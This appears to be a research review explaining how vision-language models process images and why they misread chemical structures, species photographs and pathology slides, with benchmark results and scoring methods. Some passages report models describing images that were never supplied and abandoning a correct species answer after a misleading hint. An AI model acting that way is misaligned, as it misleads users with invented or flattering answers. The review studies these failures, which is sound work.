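# Why vision-language models misread scientific images: molecule drawings, similar species and pathology slides

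## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what the three tasks demand

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen-VL families are generalist models, trained for all purposes and used on holiday photographs, charts and scientific figures alike. On specialised scientific images, VLMs make characteristic errors. They give the wrong molecule for a chemical drawing, name a related species instead of the right one, or miss the diagnostic tissue on a pathology slide. Error rates depend heavily on the model. The strongest models of late 2026 succeed on many such images, so a failure measured on a small model from 2025 does not carry over to them.

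The answer alone rarely shows where an error arose, because an image passes through several stages before the model writes its first word.

### From pixels to words

Most VLMs have three parts. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement: a vision encoder turns pixels into lists of numbers (features), a small network called the merger converts the features into a form a large language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Before any of these runs, software fits the image to a size the model accepts.

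Developers handle this step differently. Some models, such as Gemma-3, shrink or stretch every image to one fixed size. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) points out that an image 224 pixels wide and one 896 pixels wide then produce the same amount of data, and the larger one loses its extra resolution. Other models cut a large image into tiles. The models in *Qianfan-VL* (2025) use up to 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, plus a shrunken copy of the whole image as an overview. Tiling preserves detail, but the encoder processes each tile separately, so it receives an object on a border in two pieces. Qwen3-VL accepts images at or near their original size, so the amount of data grows with the image's area.

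The encoder then divides the image into small squares. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) traced this process through the encoder of a later model, Qwen3.8, which uses squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The first layer turns each square into a list of numbers. Further layers combine each square's features with information from the others, so the encoder can treat a dark curve in one square as part of a wing in the next. Finally, the merger joins each block of 2 × 2 squares into one visual token, which covers 32 × 32 pixels and carries its row and column in the image. The language model handles a visual token much as it handles a word.

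The number of visual tokens is found by dividing the image's height and width by the side of the squares the model uses. Claude models use squares of 28 × 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. An image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels therefore needs 36 squares along each side (1,000 / 28 = 35.7, rounded up), or 36 × 36 = 1,296 visual tokens. With the 32-pixel squares that OpenAI specifies for GPT-6 Astra, the same image needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares. A printed letter 14 pixels high and wide fills a quarter of one 28-pixel square, and the rest of the square contains whatever surrounds the letter.

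Every model limits the size of the images it reads. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the limits are 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 visual tokens in total. By default, the software shrinks larger images to fit both limits. A picture of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels becomes 2,576 × 1,449, and a mark 12 pixels wide shrinks to 8. Earlier Claude models reduce the same picture to 1,456 × 819 and the mark to fewer than 5 pixels. GPT-6 Astra's "high" setting allows 2,500 squares, so a 2,048 × 2,048 image shrinks to 1,600 × 1,600. Its "original" setting shrinks only extremely long images, but the system rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 squares. Someone who uploads a large figure may therefore not notice that the model's answer is based on a smaller version.

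Detail can also fade without resizing. One photograph in *ResVision* shows a shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes fall on two visual tokens and the model counts three. When the whole photograph was enlarged fourfold, the stripes spread over eight tokens and the model counted four. The enlargement gave the same pixels more tokens but added no information. To measure the effect, *ResVision* tried to reconstruct striped patterns from the final tokens with a simple linear decoder. Once a pattern repeated more often than about every 42 pixels, the decoder recovered less than half of its variation. A language model can read tokens more flexibly than a linear decoder, so detail beyond this point is hard to read but not necessarily lost.

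The visual tokens and the words of the question now form one sequence. The language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds one piece, and repeats this with the longer sequence until the answer is complete. It doesn't automatically check the finished answer against the image, although some systems let it zoom in and look again. When the visual tokens are vague, the model still produces text but relies more on patterns it learned from other text, so it can give a fluent and plausible wrong answer.

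### Training on images and captions

Vision encoders usually learn from images paired with text. One widespread method is contrastive training, which OpenAI's encoder CLIP made popular. For each batch of images and captions, it adjusts the encoder so that each image's features lie close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions. The encoder thus learns whatever helps to tell the captions apart. If no caption mentions how many petals a flower has, the training does little to make the encoder represent that number.

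Developers then connect the encoder to a language model. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) describes the two usual stages of training, first on large collections of captioned images and then on questions, instructions and good answers. Qwen3-VL's developers started with an existing encoder, SigLIP-2. They first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion tokens of images and text before the final instruction stage.

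Much therefore depends on the captions, which leave a lot out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out that someone captioning a photograph from a sports event is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to state that 37 people are standing behind a field. Omitting what the audience can see or does not need is ordinary good communication. Kamath and colleagues estimate that in LAION-2B, a collection of web images with their captions, 1.7% of captions give a count and 0.1% give a spatial relation such as "left of", while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. These estimates are rough, because they rest on keyword searches and a manual check of 100 examples of each type, but the gap is wide. Collecting more captions of the same kind does not close it, because people keep leaving out the same things.

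Biology has a related shortage of descriptive captions. Researchers and volunteers have gathered enormous numbers of photographs of organisms, but most are labelled only with a species name (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *BioCAP*). An encoder can learn from the names that two photographs show different species, but the names don't describe the bill or wing bar that an expert would point to.

*FineViT* (2026) describes web captions as brief and often mismatched to their images, and many developers now replace them with longer ones that another VLM writes. This helps, but in preliminary experiments for *TIPSv2* (2026), using long captions alone gave worse results because the detail made it too easy to match each caption to its image. The developers had to alternate them with simpler ones. The new captions can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues show a model misdescribing a hummingbird's colours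 when it was given only the photograph.

### Three tasks and what they require

A chemist draws ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, as two short lines that meet at an angle, with the letters OH at one end. Each line is a bond, and the free end and the corner each stand for a carbon atom. The hydrogen atoms attached to these carbons are left out. In SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as one line of text, ethanol is CCO, for two carbons and an oxygen. Larger molecules need parentheses for side branches, matching digits where a ring closes, and other symbols for double bonds and handedness. Converting a drawing into such notation is called optical chemical structure recognition (OCSR). Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MolRecBench-Wild*, describe it as a foundation for building large chemical datasets from published papers.

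A correct answer for a molecule drawing is an exact structure. COC contains the same atoms as CCO, which is ethanol, but it stands for dimethyl ether, a gas. A model that reads 39 of 40 atoms correctly has usually written down a different substance. OCC is also a valid way to write ethanol, so a fair test compares the structures rather than the text. Some drawings cannot be written in ordinary SMILES, such as the Markush structures common in patents, which have variable parts and stand for a whole family of molecules.

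A model can be partly right when it names an organism, because biologists sort living things into nested groups, or ranks. A photograph of a rufous hummingbird has a correct name at each rank: phylum Chordata, class Aves (birds), order Apodiformes, family Trochilidae (hummingbirds), genus *Selasphorus*, species *Selasphorus rufus*. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests VLMs on the same image at each rank. The bird's outline is enough to identify the class. To identify the species, the model must rule out Allen's hummingbird, *Selasphorus sasin*, whose females look almost identical and differ mainly in the width of the outer tail feathers. Researchers call this fine-grained recognition. The small difference must be visible in the image, and the model must attend to it and have learned which name goes with which form.

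For the pathology task, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it so that cell nuclei stand out, and scans it. This whole-slide image stores the entire slide at several magnifications and may hold billions of pixels, as *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) notes. Even the 30,000 squares that GPT-6 Astra accepts cover only about 31 million pixels, so someone must first shrink the image or cut patches (small regions) out of it. The answer is a diagnosis, such as invasive carcinoma of the breast.

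Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviPathBench*, describe how a pathologist gets there. The pathologist surveys the slide at low magnification for suspicious areas, examines the architecture of the tissue in some of them at medium magnification, and then inspects cells and nuclei at high magnification. Liao and colleagues express the two abilities involved in one formula:

p(diagnosis | slide) = Σ p(diagnosis | route, slide) × p(route | slide)

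A route is a series of regions that the model examines, and the sum runs over all possible routes. The last factor measures the search for evidence, and the factor before it measures the interpretation of that evidence. A model that interprets every patch perfectly will still fail if it rarely chooses a route through the tumour. Most pathology tests supply a ready-cut patch, so they measure only interpretation.

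For each task, researchers compare generalist models with specialist models trained for one domain. General medical models such as MedGemma, Lingshu and LLaVA-Med fall between the two.

| Domain | Specialist model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule drawings | DECIMER | Translates the picture directly into SMILES |
| Molecule drawings | MolParser | Writes an extended SMILES that covers more Markush structures |
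| Molecule drawings | MolGrapher | Uses the positions of atoms to rebuild the structure, then derives SMILES |
| Molecule drawings | MolScribe | Predicts all atoms and bonds as a graph |
| Molecule drawings | MolNexTR | Adds image features at several scales to MolScribe's method |
| Molecule drawings | GTR-Mol-VLM | A VLM that follows the structure from atom to atom |
| Molecule drawings | MarkushGrapher-2 | Reads both single molecules and Markush structures |
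| Organisms | BioCLIP-2 | An encoder that matches photographs to taxonomic names |
| Organisms | BioCAP | A version of BioCLIP trained on descriptions as well as names |
| Tissue | Patho-R1 | A VLM that answers questions about patches with written reasoning |
| Tissue | Quilt-LLaVA | A VLM that answers questions about patches |
| Tissue | SlideChat | Combines many regions to answer questions about a whole slide |

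### Four candidate explanations

When a generalist model fails at one of these tasks, the cause may be lost visual detail, missing knowledge, a weak link between what the model sees and the name for it, or the test itself. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, designed their benchmark to separate the three causes within the model and found them intertwined, so a single wrong answer can have more than one cause.

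Lost detail means that the decisive mark faded during resizing or encoding and never reached the language model in usable form. If so, a larger or closer view should repair the error, as it did for the striped shoe. There is reason to doubt that this accounts for everything. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 InternVL and QwenVL models on high-resolution images of streets, documents, aerial views and the like. They describe the error rate as

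L(N, R) = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

where N is the size of the language model, R the number of visual tokens, and e∞ a floor that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. For most questions about reading text the fitted floor was close to zero. For reasoning about aerial scenes it was 0.78, and about a third of all questions stayed wrong at every size and token count in the experiment. None of these images came from the three scientific tasks, but the result warns against treating resolution as a general cure.

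Missing knowledge means that the model receives a visual detail but never learned in training what it means. Errors should then be more common for rare species and unusual drawings. *MarkushGrapher-2* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in GPT-5 and the text-reading model DeepSeek-OCR, which produced mostly invalid chemical notation for Markush structures but valid notation more often for ordinary molecules. The paper suggests that the training data of both models contained few Markush images, but it infers this from their output and did not examine the data.

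A model may also fail at semantic grounding, which means connecting what it has learned about a species from text with the features its encoder captures in the image. Ghosh and colleagues compared several VLMs with their own vision encoders on five-option questions about objects, flowers, pets and food. The VLM Molmo answered 68.4% of the questions correctly, while its encoder, which picked the label closest to the image, reached 86.7%. The encoder had evidently preserved much of the necessary detail, but Molmo did not use it to choose the right answer. Qwen2-VL fell only 4.6 points short of its encoder, so a large gap is not inherent in the design. When an encoder has no text side to compare with, researchers train a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, on its features.

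A faulty test can make a model's score too low or too high. Rayeed and colleagues found Swedish, Danish and Norwegian entries among the common names in their source data, so correct English answers would have been marked wrong. They also had to accept *Felis concolor*, an older name for the cougar, *Puma concolor*. Other tests produce scores that are too high because the wording of a question reveals the answer or because the model saw the material in training. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* checks for this by giving 17 pathology models a blank image, then the whole slide, then the lesion itself. A model that reads the tissue should become more accurate at each step. If a model scores as well on the blank image as on the other two, its answers did not come from the slide.

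## How to tell whether a model has read the image

A model's score depends on its ability, the rule for counting near misses, and how much of the answer the question reveals. The same replies can score high under one rule and close to zero under another.

### Scoring rules and what they hide

Exact-match scoring gives one point for the correct answer and none for any other. It suits molecule drawings, where one wrong bond means a different substance. For organisms, it ignores how close a wrong answer is. Rayeed and colleagues, whose benchmark is Bio-VQA, point out that for a photograph of a warbler, exact match treats "thrush family" and "fungi" as equally wrong.

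Their alternative gives partial credit according to taxonomic distance, using a formula known as Wu-Palmer similarity:

similarity = 2 × depth of the deepest shared group / (depth of the answer + depth of the correct name)

Depth counts the ranks from the top: kingdom is 1, phylum 2, class 3, order 4, family 5, genus 6 and species 7. Suppose the photograph shows a rufous hummingbird and the model answers "Allen's hummingbird". The two species share the genus *Selasphorus*, so the answer scores 2 × 6 / (7 + 7) = 12/14, or 0.86. "House sparrow" shares only the class, birds, with the correct species and scores 6/14, or 0.43. A vaguer answer can score higher than a wrong species. The answer "bird" has a depth of 3 and scores 6 / (3 + 7) = 0.60. An average of 0.8 may come from a model that never names the right species, so the average means little without the exact-match score.

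Chemists use a comparable measure for molecules, called Tanimoto similarity. Software breaks each structure into small fragments and lists which ones occur. The similarity is the number of fragments that two molecules share, divided by the number that occur in either. If the correct molecule has 40 fragments, the model's answer has 42, and 36 of them match, the similarity is 36 / (40 + 42 − 36) = 0.78. Common versions of the list ignore handedness, so a molecule and its mirror image score 1 even when only one of them works as a drug. Many versions also record only whether a fragment occurs, not how often, so a long carbon chain with two atoms too many can score 1. A reply that is not valid notation has no fragments to compare, and a test that leaves such replies out of the average overstates the model's accuracy.

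When the task is to find something in the picture, testers compare the model's region with one that an expert marked. They usually divide the area the two regions share by the total area they cover (intersection over union). Two equal boxes that overlap by half score only 1/3, because the shared half is one of the three halves they cover together. Some tests also report recall, the share of the expert's region that the model covered. Recall can mislead on its own, because a box around the entire image always has perfect recall. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, looked at which parts of a pathology image received the most weight inside a model while it processed the name of a structure. For Qwen3-VL-8B, on one set of 120 images, these parts covered 80.3% of the marked tissue, but only 10.1% of their area lay inside the marks.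 Internal weights are indirect evidence of what a model uses, and weights spread this widely do not show that it found the structure.

Multiple choice makes marking easier but changes the task. On the same images, the 18 models in Bio-VQA picked the right common name from four options 64.5% of the time, but produced it without options only 3.9% of the time. The wrong options were chosen at random from the same class, so a hummingbird might appear with an owl, a duck and a gull, and a model that knows only the general shape of a hummingbird would choose correctly. Rayeed and colleagues are therefore probably too generous when they conclude that the models have the knowledge but cannot retrieve it.

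### Scores without the image

An image-blind baseline is the score that a rule or model reaches without seeing the image. The simplest rule gives the same answer every time. Half of the photographs in Bio-VQA's naming task show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so answering "Chordata" every time scores 0.50 at phylum. Three of the 18 models did worse than that. To correct for the baseline, Rayeed and colleagues calculate

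lift = (S − φ) / (1 − φ)

where S is the model's score and φ the baseline. A lift of 0 means that the model did no better than the fixed answer, and 1 is a perfect score. The models' average of 0.725 at phylum becomes a lift of 0.45. At class, the most common answer earns only 0.10, and an average of 0.545 becomes 0.49. The raw scores suggest that the models are much better at phylum, but most of that advantage comes from the abundance of chordates.

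Testers can set a stricter baseline than a fixed answer by giving a model the question without the image, so that it can still use the question's wording. Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* for MultiPathQA, a set of 934 questions about 868 whole-slide images. GPT-5 answered from the text alone, and then again while choosing regions of the slide to enlarge.

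| Task in MultiPathQA | Questions | GPT-5 without the slide | GPT-5 with the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer type, from 30 | 221 | 2.3% | 32.3% |
| Organ, from 20 | 191 | 6.2% | 54.1% |
| Prostate cancer grade, from 6 | 197 | 5.3% | 23.4% |
| SlideBenchVQA | 197 | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| Pathologist-written questions (ExpertVQA) | 128 | 45.3% | 57.0% |

When the question is only which of 20 organs a slide shows, the text contains no clue, so the gain of 48 points must come from the image. By contrast, a language model wrote SlideBenchVQA's questions from pathology reports, and GPT-5 answered only about 8 more of the 197 correctly with the slide than without it. That gap of 4 points could be chance, because each of the two scores has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. GPT-5 scored 52.5% when software showed it random regions instead of the ones it chose, slightly less than with no slide.

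Two pathologists wrote the ExpertVQA questions to require a search of the slide, and on these questions the gain was 11.7 points, or 15 questions. GPT-5 still answered 45.3% correctly without the slide, because the text contained clues to the answers. Random guessing among four options would give 25%.

For the grading task, the right baseline is 16.7%, the score a model would get by assigning every slide the same grade, rather than the model's text-only score. The figures for cancer type, organ and grade average the success rate over all categories, so a model that always gives the same grade gets one of the six categories right. Quilt-LLaVA scored exactly 16.7% from patches, and its score didn't vary when Buckley and colleagues resampled the slides, which is what happens when a model always gives the same answer. GPT-5 scored 23.4%, which is 18 points above its text-only score but only about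 7 points above the 16.7% baseline.

Models often score well on image benchmarks without the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models, including Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed from six general and medical benchmarks. This ratio includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% with images would keep half its accuracy by guessing at random among four options. Guessing is a less likely explanation for another of the paper's results. A small text-only model was trained on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back from training, it outscored the leading VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

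The wording of the prompt also affects the score. When a question mentions an image that isn't there, models often describe one anyway, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess. A text-only test with such a prompt will therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the text.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the habit to training. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers. The paper compares the best model that ignores images with the best model that uses them:

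loss of the image-blind model − loss of the full model = β

If the text of most training questions gives the answer away, training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. Across ten domains, including the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though this is a lenient count because five models have five chances to guess.

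A model that can answer many questions without the image may still use the image when it has one. A pathologist could also guess many answers from the text but would still look at the slide. If adding the image raises the score only slightly, the test cannot distinguish reading from guessing. A single reply doesn't show which the model did either, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) classifies replies by comparing what a model writes with and without the image.

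### Changing the options and swapping the picture

Replacing the image is more informative than removing it. The preprint *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports stress tests that did both, using multiple-choice questions about X-rays, skin photographs, pathology images and other medical pictures. It covers GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. *Nature Medicine* published what appears to be a later version in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

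One study tested models on 175 questions from the NEJM benchmark that clinicians agreed require the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, where chance is 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer. Accuracy alone therefore makes GPT-4o look like the worst model, even though declining is the right response when the image is missing.

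The team then replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell to 20.0%, exactly chance, so the original options must have contained clues to the answer. GPT-5 may have recognised published questions from its training data, or some diagnoses may be more likely to be correct when listed with those particular alternatives. With the image, the same change raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The images were the same, so a large part of the difficulty came from how closely the wrong options resembled the right one. Shuffling the options had much less effect. GPT-5 answered 10 fewer questions correctly without the image and 8 more with it, and both differences may be due to chance.

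For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the picture for one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. In their preprint, they interpret the drop as reliance on memorised pairs of pictures and answers, but acknowledge that the new pictures may be harder. However, a model that ignored the picture would give the same answer to both versions and be right on at most one, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so on at least a third of the questions it correctly changed its answer because the picture had changed.

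The models in the published study were old by June 2026. Newer models may follow swapped pictures more reliably, and the preprint itself found improvement from one generation to the next. The models' age matters less for the text-only results, because later models can use the same clues in the questions, and those with more medical knowledge can use them better. On five public pathology benchmarks, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured text-only averages of 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 53.5% for Gemini-3-Pro, against 32.2% for random choice. These two models also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

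### Removing questions that text can answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the benchmarks by filtering their questions. They began with 13,139 questions from the same five sources and discarded every question that two commercial models both answered correctly without the image, as well as any that at least three of five other models could answer. Two pathologists helped select 1,500 of the remaining 6,356, leaving out those with poor or mismatched images or with text in the picture that revealed the answer. The resulting benchmark, PathBind, also includes 600 questions based on an unpublished teaching atlas and 500 images with marked regions.

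The filter worked for smaller models. Without images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 22.6% on the 1,500 filtered questions, slightly below chance. Images raised its score by 18.6 points over all 2,100 questions, compared with 12.6 points on the original benchmarks.

Images raised Gemini-3-Pro's score on PathBind by 22.3 points, almost the same as the 22.5-point gain before. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro answered 54.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 50.0%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain that medical terms and answer options still contain partial clues.

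The filter also appears unreliable. On the 1,500 filtered questions alone, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.4 averaged 55.1% and 49.8% without images. They seem to be the same two commercial models used in the first round of filtering, which removed every question both had answered correctly. If their answers had stayed the same, they could not both have been right on any remaining question, so their scores could not add up to more than 100%. The scores add up to 104.9%, so some answers must have changed between the filtering and the test. A filter of this kind should run each question several times.

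PathBind also compares specialist models with the generalist models they came from. On a small test set from one of the original benchmarks, Patho-R1 beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 11.5 points with images and by 17.3 points without them. Its training in pathology had improved its guesses more than its use of the slides. The scores with images would not have shown this on their own.

### Test slides from patients in the training data

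Taking away the picture does not expose a model that recognises the picture from training. In July 2026, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, investigated how often this could happen. Most public collections of whole-slide images with text draw on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), where each slide has a barcode that identifies the institution, the patient and the slide. The audit matched the barcodes of eight training sets against four test sets and calculated

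overlap = test patients who also appear in the training set / all test patients

The WSI-Bench training set contains 92.3% of the patients in SlideBench's TCGA questions and every patient in the WSI-VQA test set. It also contains 83.1% of the patients in WSI-Bench's own test set. WSI-VQA's training and test sets have no patients in common, but every institution in the test set also appears in the training set.

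Shared institutions matter because each laboratory's stains and scanner give its slides a recognisable look. A linear probe on the features of TITAN, a pathology encoder, scored 0.98 at telling institutions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also matched slides to the right patient 20.3% of the time, 65 times the chance rate.

The evidence that overlap produced the reported gains is much weaker. The highest published score on SlideBench, 89.6%, belongs to MLLM-HWSI, whose training data includes 92.3% of the test patients. But SlideChat scored 81.2% with no shared patients, and PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5% with an overlap of 94.3%. According to Buckley and colleagues, SlideChat had a different advantage, because the same automated procedure produced its training questions and the SlideBench questions. Checking barcodes does not detect this similarity.

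Zhang, Kang and colleagues tested one model, WSI-LLaVA, on a single benchmark, SlideBench, and compared its scores on patients in its training data with its scores on other patients. In four subsets of questions, it scored 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on the patients in its training data. In the subset with the largest gap, only 14 questions were about patients outside the training data, so a single answer changes that score by 7 points. The subsets also overlap, because the endometrial cancers in one are included with colon cancers in another. The researchers concede that the size of the gap is uncertain. Their audit establishes that the test sets are contaminated, but not how much the contamination raises scores. The method also requires a public list of training slides, which the developers of models such as GPT-5 do not provide.

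### What a right or wrong answer can prove

A right answer shows that a model has read the image only if the text and the model's memory cannot explain it. Over a whole test, the model has to beat the best score obtained without the images on the same questions, whether from giving the same answer every time or from a strong text-only model, and by more than chance variation. Its answers should also change when the image changes. For specialist models, the training data must exclude the test patients and preferably their institutions. GPT-5 easily beats the no-image baseline on organs but not on SlideBenchVQA.

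A wrong answer is evidence that a model misread the image only if the answer key is correct and the scoring distinguishes wrong answers from refusals and replies in the wrong format. An expert or a specialist model must also be able to answer from the same file at the size the tested model received, because otherwise the image may not contain the answer.

Even then, the error may come from missing knowledge rather than a failure to read the image. If a model calls a rufous hummingbird an Allen's hummingbird, a tester can ask it, without any picture, how the two species differ. If it can't describe the difference in tail feathers, the error is little evidence about its vision. If it can, an enlarged view of the tail can help the tester tell whether the detail was lost or the model linked it poorly to the species.

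## Naming closely related species

Identifying hummingbird species requires fine-grained recognition, as does identifying dog breeds or aircraft models. But with species, a tester can ask about the same photograph at every taxonomic rank, from phylum down, and see where the model's answers start to go wrong.

### Accuracy from phylum to species

In November 2026, Rayeed and colleagues tested how well 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, name organisms in photographs. The models had between 3.75 and 38.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For the naming part of Bio-VQA, the researchers took 100,000 photographs from TreeOfLife-200M, a large collection of labelled images of organisms. They took 10,000 from each of ten groups, from mosses and conifers to spiders, fish and mammals, and capped the number per species so that common species would not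 dominate. The final set covers 3,403 species in 2,311 genera. The models answered one question per taxonomic rank in their own words, with a single attempt and no written reasoning beforehand.

The table shows how often the answers were exactly right. "Fixed answer" is the score for giving the most common name at that rank every time. BioCLIP-2 is the specialist model for organisms.

| Rank | Correct answer for a green treefrog | Fixed answer | Average of 18 VLMs | BioCLIP-2 |
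|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | Chordata | 50.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Class | Amphibia | 10.0% | 54.5% | 87.4% |
| Order | Anura | 11.1% | 54.1% | 82.1% |
| Family | Hylidae | 6.0% | 38.2% | 77.5% |
| Genus | *Dryophytes* | 3.5% | 24.7% | 69.1% |
| Scientific name | *Dryophytes cinereus* | 0.1% | 12.3% | 54.4% |
| Common name | green treefrog | 1.1% | 3.9% | 50.0% |

The average VLM gives the right scientific name for one photograph in eight. Accuracy falls at almost every step from broader to narrower ranks, but it is nearly the same for class and order, partly because models use outdated class names. The reference database now divides reptiles among four classes, so a model that answers "Reptilia" for a snake is marked wrong. When Rayeed and colleagues accepted outdated names, average accuracy rose by 8 points for class but only 0.7 points for scientific names. (Both averages include two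 versions of BioCLIP-2.) Outdated names therefore explain some of the class errors but almost none of the species errors.

The table suggests that when the models named the wrong species, they usually got the genus wrong too. The average model named the genus correctly for 24.7% of the photographs and the species for 12.3%, so for about 12% it had the genus right and the species wrong. Wrong species names make up 87.7% of all answers, so only about one error in seven was a mix-up within the correct genus. This is an estimate, because the models answered the two questions separately.

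Rayeed and colleagues also measured how far wrong answers were from the correct species. A distance of 1 means the two species share a genus, 2 means they share only a family, and 3 only an order. For scientific names, the models' average distances ranged from about 2.5 to 4.0, excluding replies such as "a small brown bird", which name no group in the classification. So when an open-weight model gets the species wrong, it usually gets the genus wrong too, and often the family.

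### The gap to the specialist

The best VLM scored 73.1% at the class level, compared with 87.4% for BioCLIP-2. For scientific names, the best VLM scored 26.9%, about half of BioCLIP-2's 54.4%. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was the best VLM at the class level, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model with about a quarter of the parameters, was the best at scientific names.

The comparison favours BioCLIP-2 in two ways. First, the test photographs come from TreeOfLife-200M, the dataset it was trained on, so its training data may have included many of them. Second, it chooses from a closed list of roughly 900,000 species names instead of writing its own answer. It picks the name that best matches the photograph and takes the genus, family and higher ranks from that species' entry. The length of the list makes the choice difficult, but every name on it is a real, correctly spelled species name. Rayeed and colleagues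 therefore treat BioCLIP-2's score as an optimistic upper bound.

BioCLIP-2 makes some mistakes that a VLM might avoid. It identified a white pine (*Pinus strobus*) as the white pine barkminer moth, an insect named after the tree. Restricting its list of choices to the right kingdom removed such errors and raised its score at phylum from 92.5% to 98.5%, but made almost no difference at lower ranks. Even this specialist model gets nearly half the species wrong. Some species look identical in a single photograph, and others have only a handful of images in the training data.

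### Producing a name and choosing one

The models gave the correct common name 3.9% of the time unprompted and 64.5% of the time with four options. These scores don't support Rayeed and colleagues' claim that the models know the names but cannot retrieve them, because the multiple-choice score overstates what the models know and the open-ended score understates it. If the claim is right, better prompting might improve accuracy a great deal.

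Guessing earns 25% with four options. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, a score of 64.5% corresponds to knowing 52.7% of the answers, since 0.527 + 0.473 × 0.25 = 0.645. A model can also know the answer without knowing the species, because the wrong options came from the whole taxonomic class. The 52.7% is close to the models' 54.1% accuracy at order. That may be a coincidence, but it shows that a fairly coarse idea of the animal could be enough to produce the multiple-choice score.

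The open question, however, understates how many species the models can recognise. They gave the correct scientific name for 12.3% of the photographs, three times as often as the correct common name, so they must have recognised many species whose common names were marked wrong. The scoring program compares each reply with a single recorded common name, but many species have several. BioCLIP-2, which takes its common names from its own species list, scores only 4 points lower on common names than on scientific names.

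A separate part of Bio-VQA tests retrieval better by asking several naming questions about each bird, using photographs of 200 species. Given options such as waxwing, grebe and gull, the models chose the right type of bird 83.3% of the time. Asked for the full common name without options, they were right 17.5% of the time. Another question supplied the type and asked only for the rest of the name, as in "What kind of gull is this?" This hint should have helped a lot if the models knew the species and only had trouble retrieving the name, but accuracy rose only to 27.8%. Retrieval therefore explains some of the gap, but the models still could not name the species of most of these birds when told the type.

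Yu and colleagues control how similar the multiple-choice options are in FG-BMK, their benchmark of fine-grained tasks. The wrong options at each taxonomic level come from the same parent group as the correct one, so the options for a black-footed albatross include other albatrosses. InternVL3 answered 99.8% of these questions correctly at the class level, 90.8% when the options were different genera of birds, and 61.2% when they were species of one genus. The correct name was always among the options, so failure to recall it cannot explain the drop.

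Yes-or-no questions gave a similar result. When asked whether a bird belonged to a named species, InternVL3 was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The false names came from the same genus as the bird. Qwen2.5-VL did better, with 71.5% on the yes-or-no questions and 74.0% on multiple choice. But when Yu and colleagues added a sentence suggesting a wrong species, its yes-or-no score fell to 28.7%. That is far below chance, which means the model often followed the suggestion rather than the photograph. Anyone who asks a model to confirm a tentative identification runs the same risk.

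### Lookalikes and unfamiliar animals

A model can arrive at a wrong species name in different ways. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) examined this with four small models, Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 billion. Models this small could run inside camera traps, which automatically photograph passing wildlife, often far from any internet connection. The models had to identify 96 species, either by choosing from a list of all 96 names or by writing a scientific name unaided.

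The models correctly identified the mule deer, *Odocoileus hemionus*, only 3.1% of the time. They confused it with another species of its genus, presumably the white-tailed deer. Guessing at random between the two species would be right about half the time, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the result. The other species' name may have appeared far more often in the training data, or the models may not use the features that separate the two, such as the ears and the tail.

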